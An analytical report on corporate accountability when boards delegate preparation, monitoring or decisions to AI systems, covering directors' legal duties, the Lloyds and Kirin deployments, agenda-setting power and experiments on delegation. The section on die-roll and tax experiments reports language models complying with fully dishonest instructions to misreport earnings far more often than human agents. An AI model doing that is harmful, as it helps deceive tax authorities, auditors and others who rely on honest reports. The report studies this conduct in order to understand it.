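# Accountability when company oversight is delegated to AI systems

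## What a board is for and what it means to hold a director to account

A company is a legal person, which means it can own a factory, sign a lease and borrow money. But it cannot make decisions itself, so the law has to designate people to decide on its behalf. In most large companies those people are the board of directors, whom the shareholders elect to direct the company and supervise its managers. Because directors are few and publicly named, shareholders, courts and regulators know whom to question when a company does harm or loses money.

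AI systems have started to do parts of this work. Some prepare directors' agendas and analyses, and others check whether the company follows the rules. One has a seat and a vote on the board of Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, a state-owned investment company, and a draft law in Delaware would let an AI agent run a company in place of human managers. Judging whether people can still answer for a company under these arrangements requires knowing how directors answer for it now. Delaware's rules matter most here because most large American public companies are incorporated there.

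### From shareholders to managers and back

Authority in a company starts with the shareholders, who provide the capital and elect the directors. The directors choose the chief executive and often other senior managers, whom lawyers call officers. The officers run the business and hire everyone else. Staff report to the officers, the officers to the board, and the board to the shareholders' meeting.

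Shareholders risk their money in a company but do not manage it. Under Delaware's *General Corporation Law*, the board manages the business or directs the people who do. Shareholders have the vote, and holders of a majority of the shares can normally use it to remove any or all of the directors without giving a reason. They usually need cause if the directors serve staggered terms. The statute also requires directors to be human beings (the natural-person rule).

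Courts and regulators hold directors to account from outside the company. A court can hear a claim that directors broke their duties only once somebody brings one, while a regulator, such as a securities commission or a banking supervisor, can open an inquiry on its own initiative. A softer instrument is the code of good practice that the UK's Financial Reporting Council writes for listed companies. Its 2024 revision, reproduced in White & Case's *Comparison UK Corp Governance Code 2018 UK Corp Governance Code 2024* (2024), uses a declaration to make the board accountable for effective internal controls, the company's checks against error and fraud, even though other people operate most of them.

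The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, describes a board's regular work in its *Principles of Corporate Governance*, last revised in 2023. The board reviews strategy, the annual budget and the business plan, and oversees large purchases and sales. It chooses the chief executive, monitors their performance and replaces them if necessary. It also sets top managers' pay, makes sure that the accounts are sound and independently audited, and decides how much risk the company will take. Some countries split this work between a supervisory board and a management board. Either way, most outside directors work part-time and know the company largely through papers that its managers prepare. The OECD therefore considers it good practice for directors to make sure that the systems supplying their information are sound.

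### What the law asks of a director

Directors look after other people's property, so they owe fiduciary duties, chiefly care and loyalty. In *Back to Basics*, a speech to company lawyers, Lori Will (2026) sums these up as "Be faithful. Be informed." Will is a judge on the Delaware Court of Chancery, which hears the state's company cases.

The duty of care concerns how directors make a decision, whatever the result. If the directors of a bakery chain vote to buy a rival after a ten-minute presentation, without asking to see the rival's accounts, they are careless even if the purchase turns out to be very profitable. According to the State of Delaware's *The Delaware Way*, courts look at how much time the directors had, what they read, how critically they read it and whether they sought expert advice. Directors need to read only what is material to the decision, but they may not accept management's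 information blindly. The standard for liability is gross negligence, meaning a drastic departure from what a careful director would do. Directors also have a defence if they relied in good faith on reports from officers or well-chosen experts.

Loyalty means acting in good faith for the company rather than for oneself. A director of the bakery chain violates this duty if she privately owns a warehouse and steers the company into renting it at twice the going rate. A director who has the company break the law for profit also violates it. Loyalty includes the oversight duty, which requires a good-faith effort to monitor whether managers obey the law.

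Suppose the bakery's directors study a foreign market for months, take advice, open twelve shops there and close them all within two years. The shareholders have lost money, but under the business judgment rule a court presumes that an informed, disinterested decision made in good faith should stand, so it will not ask whether the expansion was wise. Will's reason for the rule is that failed bets look foolish in hindsight. Directors who expected a lawsuit over each one would stop taking risks, and judges have no training in telling good bets from bad.

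Delaware also lets a company's charter include an exculpation clause, which frees directors from paying damages for carelessness, but not for disloyalty or bad faith. Under such a clause, the directors who bought the rival bakery without reading the documents owe no damages if the purchase turns out badly, but the director with the warehouse may still have to pay.

Directors owe all these duties to the company, so a claim for breach belongs to the company. The board would ordinarily decide whether to bring it, but directors seldom sue themselves. A shareholder may therefore bring a derivative suit, which is a claim on the company's behalf. Somebody with ten shares in the bakery chain could use one to recover the excess rent, but the money would go to the bakery, not to the shareholder.

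The best-known example is a suit by Disney shareholders over the severance the company paid Michael Ovitz, who had been its president for little more than a year. Cadwalader's *The Disney Decision* (2005), a law firm's account of the ruling, reports that the directors won on every count after a 37-day trial, even though the judge thought the board's conduct had fallen significantly short of good practice. Together, the business judgment rule, the gross negligence standard and exculpation mean that directors who are merely careless will hardly ever have to pay personally. Any comparison between AI and human directors should start from that baseline.

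How these duties apply when directors use AI is still unsettled. Martin Petrin, a law professor at York University in Canada, found that judges had given little specific guidance as of May 2026. He nonetheless thinks the existing duties are flexible enough to adapt (Petrin 2026, *AI Accountability from the Outside In*).

### Accountability as a relation

People often use "accountability" as little more than a term of praise. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), by the Dutch public administration scholar Mark Bovens, gives the word a narrower meaning that can be checked against the facts. It defines accountability as a relation between an actor and a forum in which the actor is obliged to explain and justify some conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

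This excludes much of what is called accountability. Publishing a long annual report makes a company transparent, but does not by itself make anyone answer to a forum. Consulting staff before closing a plant gives them a say beforehand, whereas accountability comes afterwards. Bovens also insists that consequences must be possible, since otherwise the actor is only supplying information. These can include losing one's post or bad publicity, as well as fines.

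Bovens was writing about the European Union's institutions, but his definition fits a company director with little adjustment. The director is the actor, and the shareholders' meeting, the court and the regulator are forums. Disney's directors had to justify themselves through a long trial. They paid no damages, but by Bovens's test they were still accountable because they could have lost.

A forum also needs a standard to judge by, and people disagree about which one. Will wants a single standard, long-term value for shareholders, and argues that directors who can invoke staff, customers or the environment when it suits them can justify anything and so answer to nobody. The OECD asks directors to also consider those other interests. One can agree with the OECD and still accept Will's point that a standard must be definite enough that a director can fail to meet it.

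Bovens's definition yields three questions to put to any case in which a board hands work to an AI system:

- **Who decided?** The minutes of the meeting name somebody, but that person may only have approved what somebody or something else had settled.
- **Who must explain?** A forum needs a person who owes it reasons and is able to give them. A director who can only report what the software produced has explained very little.
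- **Who bears the consequences?** This means the penalty, which can fall on different people from the harm. When the bakery's foreign shops close, shareholders lose money and staff lose jobs, whoever was at fault.

In a textbook company, the directors make the decisions, defend them, and pay if they go wrong. Delegation to AI can split these roles, so that software in effect makes the choice, a director has to defend it without being able to reconstruct it, and the shareholders pay.

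Even without AI, it is often hard to find out who made a decision. Bovens calls this the problem of many hands, where so many people contribute to a policy that outsiders cannot tell who did what. A forum can respond by holding the whole organisation liable, the person at the top responsible, or every member answerable, or it can judge each individual by what they did. Bovens considers individual judgement the fairest. Petrin, however, expects AI to move company law over the long term towards holding the company itself liable, with managers' personal fault playing only a marginal role. That might well get victims compensated, but fewer identifiable people would answer for what a company does.

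### Blame that lands on nobody, or on the wrong person

The philosopher Andreas Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that learning machines can cause harm for which nobody can fairly be blamed. In his account, people can justly be held responsible only if they had control, meaning that they knew the relevant facts and could have chosen otherwise. The operator of an ordinary machine can learn from the manual what to expect, so the operator answers for using it and the manufacturer answers for defects. This division no longer works when a machine keeps learning after delivery. In one of Matthias's examples, a lift system adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour. The executive misses a meeting, at considerable cost. The manufacturer could not have predicted what the lift would do, and nobody in the building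 told it to do so. Matthias calls the result a responsibility gap.

Matthias concedes in a footnote that the manufacturer might still be responsible for selling such lifts without a proper warning. Similar reasoning covers much of what happens in a boardroom, because somebody chose the system, gave it a task and kept it running. Petrin thinks true gaps are "possible but likely rare", because one can usually trace the harm to a failure of design, testing, deployment or supervision. A gap remains when everybody took reasonable care and the harm was unforeseeable, or when the offence requires intent or knowledge that no human had.

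An organisation can also lose track of responsibility without using a learning machine. In *The Unaccountability Machine*, the economist and former banking regulator Dan Davies uses the term "accountability sink" for an arrangement in which an organisation hands decisions to a rule book or a standard procedure, and afterwards nobody can find the source of a mistake. The blog post *Accountability sinks*, on 250bpm, retells one of Davies's cases. In April 1999 a cargo of 440 ground squirrels reached Schiphol Airport near Amsterdam without import papers. Staff could neither forward the animals nor send them back, and put all of them through an industrial shredder. Each step followed from a rule, but it is hard to believe that anyone free to choose would have picked that outcome.

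Working Library's *Accountability sinks* quotes a passage in which Davies explains that a sink breaks a link, so that the people a decision affects cannot alter the system by responding to it. Davies does not want to abolish sinks, however. In an interview, Salon's *Why the world stopped making sense* (2025), Davies recalls setting out to write about how terrible they were and then realising that no modern economy could run on personal decisions alone. People want a judge to follow the written law rather than a private whim. A board does nothing wrong merely by adopting an automated procedure. It should be judged on whether the people affected can still reach someone with the power to change the result.

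Blame can also fall on a person who had little control. Madeleine Clare Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) compares this person to a car's crumple zone, which takes the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, a human operator takes the blame, which protects the technology's reputation. Elish's main historical case is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct gauge for the cooling water, so the operators had to infer its level from another tank, which stayed full. Believing there was too much water, they shut off the emergency pumps, and more than a third of the core melted. Within two weeks, the *Los Angeles Times* ran a front-page headline blaming the accident mainly on human error. Yet managers, who were further from the controls,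 had left a recurring pipe problem unrepaired for weeks and cut corners on valve tests.

Elish accepts that the operators made mistakes, and a few famous accidents cannot show how common the pattern is. Directors are also less innocent than the operators when a system misleads them, because a board can refuse or replace an AI system, while the operators had to work with the control room they were given. But a single outside director who joins after the purchase, has a weekend to read the papers and cannot inspect the software is in a position much closer to the operators'.

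### Degrees of delegation

Engineers have long treated automation as a matter of degree. Elish cites a ten-level scale from 2000 by Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, which runs from a computer that gives no help to one that makes every decision without human input. A scale for company oversight needs only five levels.

| Degree | What the AI system does | What is left to people |
|---|---|---|
| Prepares | Drafts the agenda, summarises papers, runs analyses | Reading, discussing, deciding |
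| Recommends | Proposes a particular decision | Accepting or refusing it |
| Monitors | Watches the company's operations and raises alarms | Acting on the alarms that reach them |
| Votes | Casts a vote beside the human directors | Outvoting it or going along |
| Manages | Runs the business in place of human managers | Setting its limits and replacing it |

An AI adviser is a system that prepares material or makes recommendations. An AI director holds a board seat with a vote, whether or not the law recognises the seat, and an AI manager runs the business. A company may well use several of these at once.

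Monitoring gives an AI system no more legal power than recommending does, but it is a further step in delegation because directors can reject a recommendation, while they cannot respond to a problem the system fails to flag. Until the system votes, the directors keep all the formal authority, meaning the recognised right to decide. Real authority, or effective control over the outcome, often goes to whoever has the information, so some of it can shift as soon as an AI system selects what the directors will read.

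## Lloyds and Kirin: AI that prepares the agenda and the board papers

Lloyds Banking Group, one of Britain's largest banks, and Kirin Holdings, a Japanese drinks and pharmaceuticals group, both use AI advisers to prepare top-level company meetings. Neither system has a vote, but both influence which questions decision-makers consider and what they know when they answer them.

### What Lloyds disclosed

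In April 2026 *The Times* reported that Lloyds had brought an AI agent, a system that can carry out a task in several steps, into its boardroom. Lloyds was the first company in the FTSE 100, the hundred largest companies listed in London, to acknowledge doing this (Birchall, 2026, *Bots in the boardroom*). Executives and directors reportedly use the agent to plan agendas, analyse material before high-level meetings and counter human bias.

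Board Intelligence, which sells software and advice to boards, supplies the agent. Nicola Putland, the bank's corporate governance director, told Retail Banker International, a trade publication, that Lloyds was "trialling AI tools" to get faster analysis and a wider range of views before discussions. For now the bank mainly uses the agent to help executives prepare. The same agent serves both the managers who bring proposals and the directors who are supposed to question them.

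The agent works with confidential documents under strict access limits. Quinn's *Lloyds Trials AI “Boardroom Bot” in FTSE First* reports that its training covers cybersecurity, sustainability, financial analysis and acquisitions. Pippa Begg, who runs Board Intelligence, calls the present version "step one". Begg imagines later versions that interrupt a meeting when directors are about to fall into a trap, and thinks the agent could also help assess executives' performance. But Begg regards giving it a formal vote as a dangerous leap. These are a supplier's hopes for its own product. Putland's statement is more modest and leaves open how much of an agenda the agent drafts, who approves the draft, and whether directors can find out what the agent left off it.

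### How Kirin built CoreMate

Kirin has published much more than Lloyds about its system, CoreMate. The Group Executive Committee, the senior managers who run Kirin under the board, began using it in July 2025. According to Kirin Holdings' *Introducing an AI executive based on the KIRIN Digital Vision 2035* (2025), developers created twelve simulated personalities from ten years of board and executive committee data, other internal material and recent information from outside. Their specialities include marketing, finance and law, according to ARC Watching's *大手企業の導入が相次ぐ「AI社長・AI役員」* (2025), a research note published by the chemicals company Asahi Kasei.

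Managers first use CoreMate when writing a proposal. Someone who wants a new bottling line, for example, can try the idea out on the personalities, see what a finance or legal specialist might object to, and revise the paper before it goes to the committee. The system also runs during the meeting. It processes the conversation, the personalities exchange views, and the resulting points appear on a screen for the executives, who choose which ones to discuss. Kirin expected to use CoreMate in more than 30 committee meetings a year and planned to extend it to the board of directors.

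Kirin Holdings' *AI Executive “CoreMate” Rolled Out to Group Operating Companies* (2026) compares meetings from August 2024 to March 2025, before CoreMate, with those from August 2025 to March 2026. The share of remarks that added a viewpoint or changed the perspective rose by a factor of about 1.2, and the share of discussion about the medium and long term rose by a factor of about 1.4. Kirin also says that testing proposals in advance helped shorten meetings.

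These figures are weak evidence. A factor of 1.2 could mean a rise from 5% of remarks to 6%, or from 50% to 60%, and Kirin gives no comparison with a committee that didn't use the software. The group also seems to have been setting new long-term goals at the time. Its 2025 announcement refers to a management plan named for 2027, and its 2026 announcement to a vision called "Innovate2035!". Executives setting goals for 2035 will talk more about the long term even without the software. Livelier meetings also don't necessarily lead to better decisions.

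Since April 2026 Kirin has been introducing CoreMate at the executive committees of its operating companies, including Kirin Brewery and Kirin Beverage. It expects this to bring points that matter to the group into those companies' meetings "naturally" and to give the group more detailed information from them. It also plans "virtual meetings", in which CoreMate's personalities debate an agenda item and show executives how the debate led to particular options. The 2026 announcement covers only executive committees, so the board may not be using CoreMate yet.

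### How many boards use AI

The best figures from a body that sells no software come from a member poll by the GC100, an association of senior lawyers and company secretaries (the officials who organise board meetings and keep their records) at FTSE 100 companies. The poll had 109 respondents, though not all answered every question. Of those who answered, 92% had not introduced AI for taking minutes, and the same share did not use outside suppliers' AI to prepare board packs, the bundles of papers that directors receive before a meeting. Nail reports in *AI takes first tentative steps into FTSE 100 UK Boardrooms* that 37% favoured using AI in the boardroom, 36% opposed it and 27% were undecided. These percentages are shares of people rather than of boards, because the 109 respondents came from at most 100 companies and some companies must have had more than one respondent.

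Much of the other evidence comes from vendors. In June 2026 Board Intelligence, which supplies Lloyds's agent, published a survey of more than 400 outside directors, chief executives and finance chiefs in Britain, the United States, the Nordic countries and the Middle East. According to The Global Recruiter's *AI puts Board decision-making under pressure* (2026), 8% expected no meaningful change in how boards operate over the next five years and another 32% expected only minor adjustments. The report on the survey treats this as a sign that boards underestimate the coming changes. Board Intelligence has a commercial interest in that conclusion, and the respondents may be right. In a Board Intelligence survey that Birchall cites, 49% of directors said their board was reviewing which decisions should remain with humans.

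*The rise of AI board members* (Bana and Julka, 2026) cites a finding by the business software company SAP that about 74% of executives had more confidence in business advice from AI than from colleagues or friends. SAP also sells AI products, and having confidence in advice is different from acting on it. Boards' actual use of AI still seems fairly modest. Joanne McEnteggart of IQ-EQ, which administers around 30,000 board meetings a year, told Birchall that AI mostly summarises papers and tidies up minutes. Some boards have reportedly also used it to break a deadlock, which is normally the chair's job.

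### Items, options and summaries

Whoever prepares a meeting can affect its outcome without voting or saying anything false. They can do so by choosing which items go on the agenda, which options each item offers, how the papers summarise them and the order of the votes.

An item that never reaches the agenda does the most damage because it leaves so little trace. Suppose the bakery chain from the previous section has ovens that keep failing safety checks, and the system that drafts the June agenda leaves this out because it ranks the problem below a refinancing and a new logo. The directors never hear about the ovens, and the minutes contain no decision that anyone could question later. CoreMate's comments during a meeting could alert the directors to a problem the managers had forgotten, but only if it appears somewhere in the material the software draws on.

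Restricting the options also gives power to the person who writes the board paper. Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas and the Status Quo*, analysed public spending decisions in which voters can only accept an official's proposal or fall back on the status quo, such as last year's budget or no spending at all. The same logic applies in a boardroom. Suppose the director with the deciding vote wants to spend £10 million on ovens, and dislikes spending too much as much as spending too little. If the only alternative is to spend nothing, she will accept a proposal for £19 million, because it is £9 million from her ideal and zero is £10 million from it. If refusing would leave last year's £8 million budget in place, she will reject anything above £12 million.

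In general, if the deciding voter's ideal is *m* and the fallback is a lower amount *q*, a manager who wants as much as possible can get up to 2*m* − *q*. The lower the fallback, the more the manager can get. Adding a £10 million option to the paper would remove this power. An AI system that habitually drafts papers as "approve or reject" will give this power to whoever wrote the proposal, even though the system has no stake in the decision.

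Summaries leave out most of their source material, and two accurate ones can support opposite decisions. "Sales at the foreign shops grew 40% this year" and "the foreign shops have lost money every month since they opened" may both be true, but a director who reads only the first will probably vote to open more shops. Nail reports that some GC100 members had a related worry about minutes, because they could not see how the software selected what to include. Minutes matter for accountability because courts and regulators often have to rely on them. The Australian case of Centro tested a separate issue, directors' own liability for relying on the papers they are given.

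### Why the order of votes matters

The effect of order is less obvious, but an example with three directors and three proposals shows it. Say the bakery can afford only one of three projects: a new factory (A), the purchase of a rival (B) or a move into frozen goods (C). The directors rank them as follows.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Director 1 | A | B | C |
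| Director 2 | B | C | A |
| Director 3 | C | A | B |

The chair puts two proposals to a vote, and the winner then faces the remaining one. Assume first that the directors vote sincerely, meaning that each always votes for whichever of the two proposals they prefer. Directors 1 and 3 prefer A to B, so A beats B by two votes to one. Directors 1 and 2 prefer B to C, so B beats C. Directors 2 and 3 prefer C to A, so C beats A. The majority's preferences are circular, so no proposal beats both of the others.

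If the chair starts with A against B, A wins and then loses to C. If the chair starts with B against C, B wins and then loses to A. If the chair starts with C against A, C wins and then loses to B. In each case the proposal that the chair holds back wins, so a chair who knows the rankings can pick the result.

Directors who know one another's rankings can try to defend themselves by looking ahead and voting strategically. If the first vote is A against B, they can all work out that A would lose to C in the second vote, while B would beat C. The first vote therefore decides whether the final winner is C or B. Director 1 likes C least, so she votes for B even though A is her favourite. Director 2 also votes for B, which goes on to win. The same reasoning gives a result for the other two orders.

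| First vote | Held back | Winner if directors vote sincerely | Winner if they vote strategically |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | C | C | B |
| B against C | A | A | C |
| C against A | B | B | A |

Strategic voting removes the advantage of the proposal held back, but each of the three orders still produces a different winner, so the chair can choose the winner by planning one step further ahead.

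This problem depends on circular preferences, which are fairly unusual. Three directors can rank three proposals in 216 different combinations, of which only 12 form a circle. In the other 204, one proposal beats each of its rivals head to head, so it wins whichever pair the chair puts to a vote first. Boards also settle many matters by talking until everyone agrees, without a series of votes.

But an agenda that groups the options can change the result even without a circle. Suppose the board is choosing between a new factory in the north, a new factory in the south, and modernising the old one. Director 1 ranks them north, modernise, south. Director 2 ranks them south, modernise, north. Director 3 ranks them modernise, north, south. Modernising would beat either new factory in a straight vote. But the agenda begins with the reasonable-looking question "Do we build new or modernise?" Directors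 1 and 2 each have a new factory as their first choice, so they vote to build. In the next vote the north beats the south, because Directors 1 and 3 prefer it. The board has chosen a factory that two of its three members liked less than modernising. Director 2 could have avoided this result, his last choice, by voting to modernise at the start, but only if he had foreseen how the second vote would go.

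### The flying club experiment

The economist Charles Plott and his co-author Michael Levine tested agenda influence on real people after taking part in a vote at their flying club. *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* (Plott and Levine, 1978) describes how the large club had to choose a new fleet of aircraft. Earlier discussions had cut hundreds of thousands of possible fleets to a few hundred. Members disagreed strongly about the remaining options, and the club was to decide by majority vote at a single meeting.

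Plott (1986) acknowledges in *Dimensions of Parallelism* that the agenda was designed to lead the club to the fleet that one member liked best. The other members did not know this. The club followed the agenda and chose that fleet.

The club might have chosen the same aircraft anyway, so the researchers recreated the decision in a laboratory. They took the preferences that members had given in a questionnaire after the vote and altered them slightly to make it harder for the agenda to work. They gave experimental subjects these preferences by paying each one an amount that depended on which option the group chose. Subjects knew only their own payments. The researchers labelled the fleets with letters so that feelings about aeroplanes wouldn't interfere, and offered fewer options than the club had faced. One group of experiments used an agenda mathematically identical to the club's. When the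 researchers changed the agenda and kept the preferences fixed, the decisions changed.

Plott considers the laboratory result beyond serious doubt but is more cautious about the club. Concluding that the agenda determined the club's choice requires assuming that the members' real preferences were close to those in the experiment, and that people vote in a club as they do in a laboratory. Applying the result to a company board is a further step, because the flying club met only once, while directors meet repeatedly. They can ask the chair to change an agenda, and may eventually notice that the chief executive always gets the outcome she wants. Plott and Levine said they did not know the limits of the circumstances in which an agenda has such power.

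Noticing may not be enough, though. Fischbacher and Schudy's *Agenda Control and Reciprocity in Sequential Voting Decisions* reports a laboratory experiment in which committees voted on a known series of yes-or-no proposals. In some committees, a chair set the order of the votes. Chairs chose an order that benefited themselves, and members did little to punish them, partly because chairs returned other people's support more often than ordinary members did.

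### What boards gain

Managers already have these powers. They write most of the papers a board reads and usually have a large say in its agenda. An agenda that software helped to prepare should therefore be compared with one that came from executives whose own performance was under review.

Bana and Julka, who work on legal policy at the International Bar Association, see the board's dependence on managers for information as a structural weakness that AI could reduce. A director could use AI to compare the company with its competitors. She could also use it to search years of old board packs for inconsistencies, which few part-time directors would do themselves. At the bakery, she might discover that management has promised profits from the foreign shops "within twelve months" in each of the last four annual plans.

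This benefit depends heavily on who controls the system and what goes into it. A tool that draws only on documents management wrote will let directors read management's view faster. CoreMate includes outside information, but Kirin's managers built it for their own committee, largely from the company's own records. It may well improve their decisions, but it was not designed to help anyone oversee the managers.

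Boards and executives can also ask AI to challenge their plans. Birchall mentions a chief executive who has it play an activist investor (a shareholder who buys into a company to force changes) and a director at an acquisitive company who asks it to argue against every deal. Many boards would benefit from hearing the case against a purchase before they vote on it. Brian Stafford, who runs the board software company Diligent, thinks this spares directors awkward arguments because none of them has to play devil's advocate. The drawback may be that directors can ignore an AI's objection more easily than a colleague's, because they know a colleague who opposes a deal can vote against it, demand an answer in the minutes or resign.

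The most useful evidence comes from Giesswein, an Austrian company where researchers brought AI into executive meetings. According to Bana and Julka's summary of the study, the AI prompted executives to consider alternatives they might otherwise have missed. It helped mainly by breaking habits of thought and slowing decisions enough for people to reflect, and this depended on executives questioning its output. That is hard to reconcile with the reasons Kirin Holdings gave for CoreMate, which included quicker decisions and less time in meetings. A company could perhaps have both speed and reflection if better papers saved time on routine items and left more for hard ones. But if it measures success by shorter meetings, it will be tempted to cut the reflection that made the AI useful at Giesswein.

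### What changes when AI does the preparing

The most obvious difference is scale. Steering the flying club took a carefully designed agenda for one meeting, whereas a system like CoreMate can take part in every committee meeting across a group of companies and shape proposals before any committee sees them. A small tendency, such as favouring projects with clear figures over ones with uncertain benefits, would hardly matter in a single paper but could change what kind of company Kirin becomes if it were repeated over hundreds of them.

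The directors may also come to depend on one shared source. Suppose that each of five directors, reading the full board pack alone, has a 30% chance of overlooking a warning about the ovens. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all five miss it is 0.3⁵, or about one in 400. If all five instead read the same AI summary, which omits the warning 30% of the time, the board misses it 30% of the time. The real gap is smaller, because directors read the same pack and often think alike, so their mistakes are never fully independent. The example still gives some support to Mark Freebairn, a board recruiter who told Birchall that AI could become a new source of groupthink.

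Sharing a system with management creates another problem, which supporters of AI dissent seem to overlook. At Kirin, a manager can rehearse a proposal with the same twelve AI personalities that will later comment on it in front of the committee. By then the manager has answers ready for most of their likely objections. The committee may take these answers as a sign of the proposal's quality, when the paper has only been tailored to those personalities. Something similar could happen at Lloyds if executives and directors prepare with the same agent. Objections from a person who had not seen the proposal before would be harder to anticipate.

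For accountability, the most important difference between an AI system and a person who sets an agenda is that the system can influence a decision in ways nobody intended. Somebody wanted the flying club to buy a particular fleet. A bakery manager who keeps the ovens off the agenda also has a reason, and a court that found it might well call it bad faith. CoreMate draws on ten years of Kirin's discussions. If executives paid little attention to some risk during those years, the system may raise fewer points about it now, without anyone having chosen that. A shareholder who later asked why the risk never came up would find no motive and perhaps nobody to blame. At worst the directors were careless in trusting the system, and in Delaware an exculpation clause would usually protect them from paying damages for that.

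In other cases somebody does intend the influence, but the people in the meeting cannot easily tell. A point that CoreMate raises at Kirin Brewery's executive committee may reflect the brewery's circumstances or the parent company's priorities. Head office is entitled to press its priorities on a subsidiary, but they look more neutral than they are when they appear as text on a screen. If an executive presents them at the meeting instead, the brewery's managers know whose view they are hearing and can argue with that person.

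Both companies can still name the people who decided. Those people's real authority, in a sense that economists have modelled, depends on how much of the preparation they can check. Explaining a decision is harder than naming who made it, because a chair who can justify the agenda she approved still cannot give reasons for leaving out an item she never saw.

Early adopters in the GC100 poll have the company secretary or a colleague review AI-drafted minutes, according to Nail. This makes a named person responsible for the text and should catch many errors, but it will not catch omissions unless the reviewer also checks the source material. A board could ask the company secretary to keep a list of the items and options that the system considered and dropped, and let any director restore one. The list would take some work to maintain, and directors might seldom read it, but a court or regulator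 could then question the secretary about what was left out.

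## Experiments on people who hand decisions to machines

At Lloyds and Kirin, people still make the decisions, and the minutes can record who they are. Even so, they may stop acting as though they are accountable for the results. Psychologists and economists have tested this in experiments where people hand a task to a machine, take its advice, or judge someone else who did.

Relying on a machine could weaken personal responsibility in three ways. A director might feel less responsible for the outcome, other people might blame her less for it, or she might check the work less carefully. Any of these can happen without the others. Suppose a director of the bakery chain votes to close twelve shops after reading only an AI summary. She may feel responsible for the closures even though she never checked the figures, and the staff may blame her whether or not she does.

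### Reporting die rolls through a machine

The best-known of these experiments is about honesty. In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) asked people to report ten die rolls they had seen in private. Participants earned the reported number in cents for each roll, so they could earn more by lying. The first study had 597 participants in four groups.

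| Who reported | What the participant did | Share who were honest |
|---|---|---|
| The participant | Reported each roll | About 95% |
| A machine following rules | Specified which number to report for each possible roll | About 75% |
| A machine learning from examples | Chose one of three sets of training data: honest, partly inflated or all sixes | About 50% |
| A machine pursuing a goal | Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

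In a second study, with 801 people, those offered a machine could choose whether to use it. About half did, and their honesty rates were close to those in the first study.

Köbis and colleagues explain the pattern by most people's reluctance to see themselves as dishonest. Someone who writes "if the die shows 2, report 6" has told the machine to lie, whereas someone who turns a dial towards profit can leave the method to the machine. This is consistent with people cheating more when they set goals than when they wrote rules. It does not explain why honesty fell by about twenty percentage points even when people had to spell out the lie, a drop the researchers had not expected. They also asked participants about their moral emotions and found no clear pattern. So the study shows that people cheat more through a machine, but not that they feel less responsible when they do. Some participants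 may have taken the dial's profit setting as a sign that the experimenters didn't mind cheating.

Later studies used language models, which take instructions in ordinary words. The researchers had 390 people write instructions for both a human agent and a machine agent. About a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, with no clear evidence that people asked machines for it more often than humans. But machines complied with fully dishonest instructions much more often than humans did. When told to cheat fully, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied 98% of the time, and Llama 3.3 complied 79% of the time. In another task, participants had to declare earnings for a 35% tax that went to the Red Cross, and the models complied with about 60% of the instructions to declare nothing. Across the two tasks, human agents complied with only about 25% to 40% of fully dishonest instructions,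 although refusing cost them money.

All four models are now well behind the best ones, so these rates may not hold for a system a board would buy today. Adding an explicit ban on misreporting to the user's instructions also reduced compliance considerably. But the comparison shows a weakness in replacing staff with software. If the bakery's chief executive tells the finance team to count next year's sales as this year's, an accountant may refuse or go to the auditors. A company that automates the accountant's job loses that check unless somebody builds a substitute.

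Boards usually set goals and leave the method to managers, which makes the 15% figure worrying. But participants in the experiment had little at stake. Reporting ten sixes earned them 60 cents and risked no penalty, whereas a director who has the company break the law for profit may have to pay damages herself. That risk should deter her from asking for anything openly dishonest. It will probably deter her less from setting an ambitious target and never asking how the system meets it, because bad faith would then be hard to prove.

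### Feeling responsible

In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) measured how responsible people felt when an AI system limited their choices. They had 274 people supervise a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies. Each time, the screen listed six possible actions, and the AI system left six, four, two or one of them available, depending on the participant's group. In the last emergency, the drone crashed whatever the participant did. People with one available action felt less responsible for the crash than everyone else, while people with two felt about as responsible as people with six. Participants could also reject every action, but they did so in fewer than 2% of decisions, probably because refusing could not save the drone.

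This result is only partly reassuring for boards, because a board paper with two options might keep directors feeling responsible even if one of the options is hopeless. Faas and colleagues warn designers against such "pseudo-choices". If somebody else has picked the options, directors may feel fully responsible for a decision they hardly controlled.

Another set of experiments found that working with AI made people feel more responsible. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four studies with about 1,800 people in total. The studies used scenarios in which a two-member team at a bank made a harmful mistake, such as discriminating against loan applicants. In one study, participants imagined being on the team and rated their own responsibility out of 100. They gave themselves 47.8 on average when their teammate was an AI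 system and 40.8 when it was a person. Two other studies found gaps of about ten points. According to Nyilasy and colleagues, people see AI as having little freedom to choose, so they assign more of the responsibility to the human.

The two findings are compatible because they rest on different comparisons. Faas and colleagues varied how much choice the AI left people, while Nyilasy and colleagues replaced a human colleague with an AI. A director may therefore feel more responsible when an AI adviser replaces a consultant, but less responsible if the AI leaves her nothing to choose. Neither study included a group who decided entirely alone, and neither tested people with legal duties. Nyilasy and colleagues also relied on imagined mistakes and did not register their studies in advance, a step that makes it harder to pick favourable analyses afterwards.

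### Who gets the blame

People were shifting blame onto delegates long before AI. Bartling and Fischbacher (2012), in *Shifting the Blame*, quote a turnaround firm that advertised its interim executives partly by saying they could make unpopular decisions and then leave, so that the permanent leadership would start "untainted". To measure the effect, they put students in Zurich into groups of four with 20 points to share. One member, the "divider", could split the points fairly, with five each, or unfairly, with nine each for the divider and a potential delegate and one each for the two receivers. The divider could also let the delegate choose. One receiver could then give up a point to take up to seven points from the others.

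In a separate version, the divider could pass the choice to a computerised die, which had a 40% chance of picking the unfair split. The table gives the average punishment after an unfair split.

| How the unfair split came about | Points taken from the divider | Points taken from the delegate |
|---|---|---|
| Divider chose it | 4.27 | 0.75 |
| Delegate chose it | 1.31 | 3.96 |
| Divider chose it, in the version with a die | 4.64 | 0.35 |
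| Die chose it | 2.98 | 0.68 |

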